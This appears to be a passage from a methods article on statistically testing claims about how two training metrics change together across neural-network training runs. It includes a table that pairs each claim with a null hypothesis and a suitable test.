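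The score may still be useful for timing. In the study, using the score to choose when to stabilise training led to about 7% lower divergence than choosing the same number of periods by gradient or update size. A researcher who only wants to know when to intervene can use the score without showing that it measures something separate from the learning rate.

### Claims, null hypotheses and tests

The table matches five common claims to the null hypotheses that must be false for the claims to hold, and shows what happens when every metric changes linearly in every run.

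| Claim | Null hypothesis | Suitable test | Result with ramps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both metrics change during training | For at least one metric, early and late values have the same distribution | Compare early and late values across runs, separately for each metric | Rejects, given enough runs |
| They change at the same steps | The timing of changes in one metric is unrelated to the timing in the other | Linear shift test, if the changes in one metric are stationary; with several runs, correlate the steps at which the metrics turn | All shifts tie; there are no turning points to correlate |
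| The link is specific to a component | A component's metric matches its own effect no better than a comparable component's effect | Mismatched-component pairing within a layer | All pairings tie |
| Runs that differ in one metric differ in the other | The two histories are independent across runs | Run swapping, or Harris's partial-correlation test if a third series may explain the link | All assignments tie |
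| Changing one metric changes the other | Intervening on one metric has no effect on the other | Randomised interventions that change only the first metric directly | Depends on the intervention |

The first claim doesn't require a correlation between checkpoints. If a metric rises in all six of six independent runs, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.031, and the analyst can repeat the test for the other metric.

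The second claim is hardest to test when each metric turns at the same step in every run, because the linear shift test is then unreliable and there is no variation in timing to correlate across runs. The analyst can still report the two steps and how much they vary between runs. Finding out whether the turns are linked requires changing the training recipe enough to move one of them and checking whether the other moves too.
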